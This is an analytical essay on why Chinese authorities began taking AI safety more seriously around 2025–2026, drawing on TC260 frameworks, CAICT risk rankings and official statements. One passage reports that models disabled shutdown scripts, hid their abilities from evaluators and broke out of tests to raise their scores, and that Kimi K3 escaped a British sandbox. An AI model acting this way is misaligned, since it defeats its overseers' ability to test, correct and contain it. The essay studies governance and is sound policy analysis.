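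The intended audience is a better test of these explanations than the date. CnAISDA was set up mainly to deal with foreigners, which suggests that China wanted a seat in international discussions. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though it had an official English translation. China released it at a domestic event and the following week presented a different initiative at the UN, on spreading AI through the economy. If the framework had been mostly for show, the UN would have been the obvious place to present it.

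The April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the group of senior officials who lead the Communist Party, also suggests real concern at home. It was the Politburo's second study session on AI. Besides the warning about unprecedented risks, the official summary called for technical monitoring, risk alerts and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought that regulation might follow and that the scientists behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

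The session shows that AI risk had reached the party's top leaders, but not which risk worried them most. "Unprecedented" could refer to unemployment or political instability as much as to loss of control. The proposed measures were partly old, since the 2017 plan already included early warning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* treats the leadership's interest as part of a wider rise in attention to AI safety in China's national security planning in early 2025. Such planning can easily combine protection from AI with protection from other countries.

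### 2026: capable models and rivalry together

In spring 2026 Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Gewirtz linked the Trump administration's new interest in AI safety directly to Mythos. Sheehan thought Washington, not Beijing, was pushing to put the subject on the May summit's agenda. China had been open to talks the year before, so the return of talks is better evidence of a change of mind in Washington than of Chinese motives.

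The effect of Mythos in Beijing was less clear. Some people told Sheehan that Chinese officials saw it as another familiar cyber problem, while others said the officials were shaken. On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in an essay that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. The two explanations predict the same reaction here, because the models were both evidence of what AI could do and possible weapons in a rival's hands. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that one of the six main AI risks Chen named was a threat to China's political regime.

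TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives somewhat more support to the technology explanation. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of tests into real systems to improve their scores. It also treats flaws in open models, many of them Chinese, as a risk, so TC260 was worried about more than American products. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a British government sandbox, an isolated test environment meant to contain it, in August.

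But the same document supports the other explanations. It names WAICO as a platform for cooperation, which fits the wish for a say in international AI governance. It lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk, which reflects rivalry. Its warning about self-improving AI closely resembles what foreign scientists had been saying for years. Because the document had so many contributors, it probably had more than one cause.

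Rivalry also limited what Beijing would accept. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. If evidence of danger had been the only influence on the government, it might at least have considered a mutual slowdown.

Sheehan also described a domestic pattern that could explain some of the timing. Chinese authorities first controlled political speech on the internet, then encouraged businesses to use it, and only later dealt with its wider effects. AI seems to be following the same sequence, with speech controls from 2021 to 2023 and then a campaign for adoption. On this account, officials would have turned to broader risks around 2026 even without Mythos, though not necessarily to loss of control. Sheehan's example of the latest stage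 was a regulation on humanlike chatbots, which addresses addiction and effects on children.

### How narrow is the shift?

The strongest evidence that concern remains narrow is a November 2025 report from inside the state that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. AI Safety in China and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* both identify CAICT as the publisher. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

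| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms already visible in current systems | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Likely but less severe |
| Medium-low | Self-aware AI and loss of control | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon and dependent on immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or with limited effects | Little threat so far |

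CAICT wanted long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it. But its method gives a very unlikely disaster a modest rank however bad it would be, whereas many people who work on catastrophic risk think irreversible harm deserves attention even at low odds. CAICT gave more attention to dangers it could measure. In its tests of coding models, for example, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

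The ranking fits the technology explanation, under which loss of control should rise on CAICT's list as the evidence for it grows. TC260 treated loss of control more seriously in Framework 3.0 ten months later, but this does not show that CAICT had changed its view, because the two bodies answer to different parts of the government.

Six people account for almost half the Chinese signatures on the first four IDAIS statements. One of them, Zeng Yi, co-led a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises. The report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, discussed loss of control and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous models. Its list of about 40 expert contributors includes staff from CAICT, BAAI and Alibaba Cloud, so Zeng's circle was reaching other institutions. But the official summaries of the conference's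 opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

The regulator's work in 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. In May it issued joint guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under these, developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Unlike the scientists who sign international statements, the regulator can affect Chinese companies directly.

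"Loss of control" in these documents may still mean something fairly ordinary. The CISS glossary distinguishes between a system failing to follow rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. An agent that deletes the wrong files would fit the first description but wouldn't threaten anyone's survival. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that TC260's 90-page study of agents concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, with some signs of concern about human control. Framework 3.0 goes further by calling for international guidelines on catastrophic risk, but it also describes innovation and development as the "first priority".

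By contrast, the regulator's standards of March 2025, which companies must follow, put political content first. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found that ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 safety commitments had also helped to write these standards. He concluded that claims that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging deserve caution. He is right about those standards, but he was writing before the second and third frameworks came out.

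A national AI law could do more to settle this argument than another framework. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or release of AI that threatens human survival. Judging by its legislative plans, China was in no hurry to pass an AI law in 2025, and Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal experts disagreed about whether the country needed one. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation. If the law included the power Zhou proposes, the government could legally stop Chinese companies from developing or releasing AI that poses the danger the scientists have been warning about.
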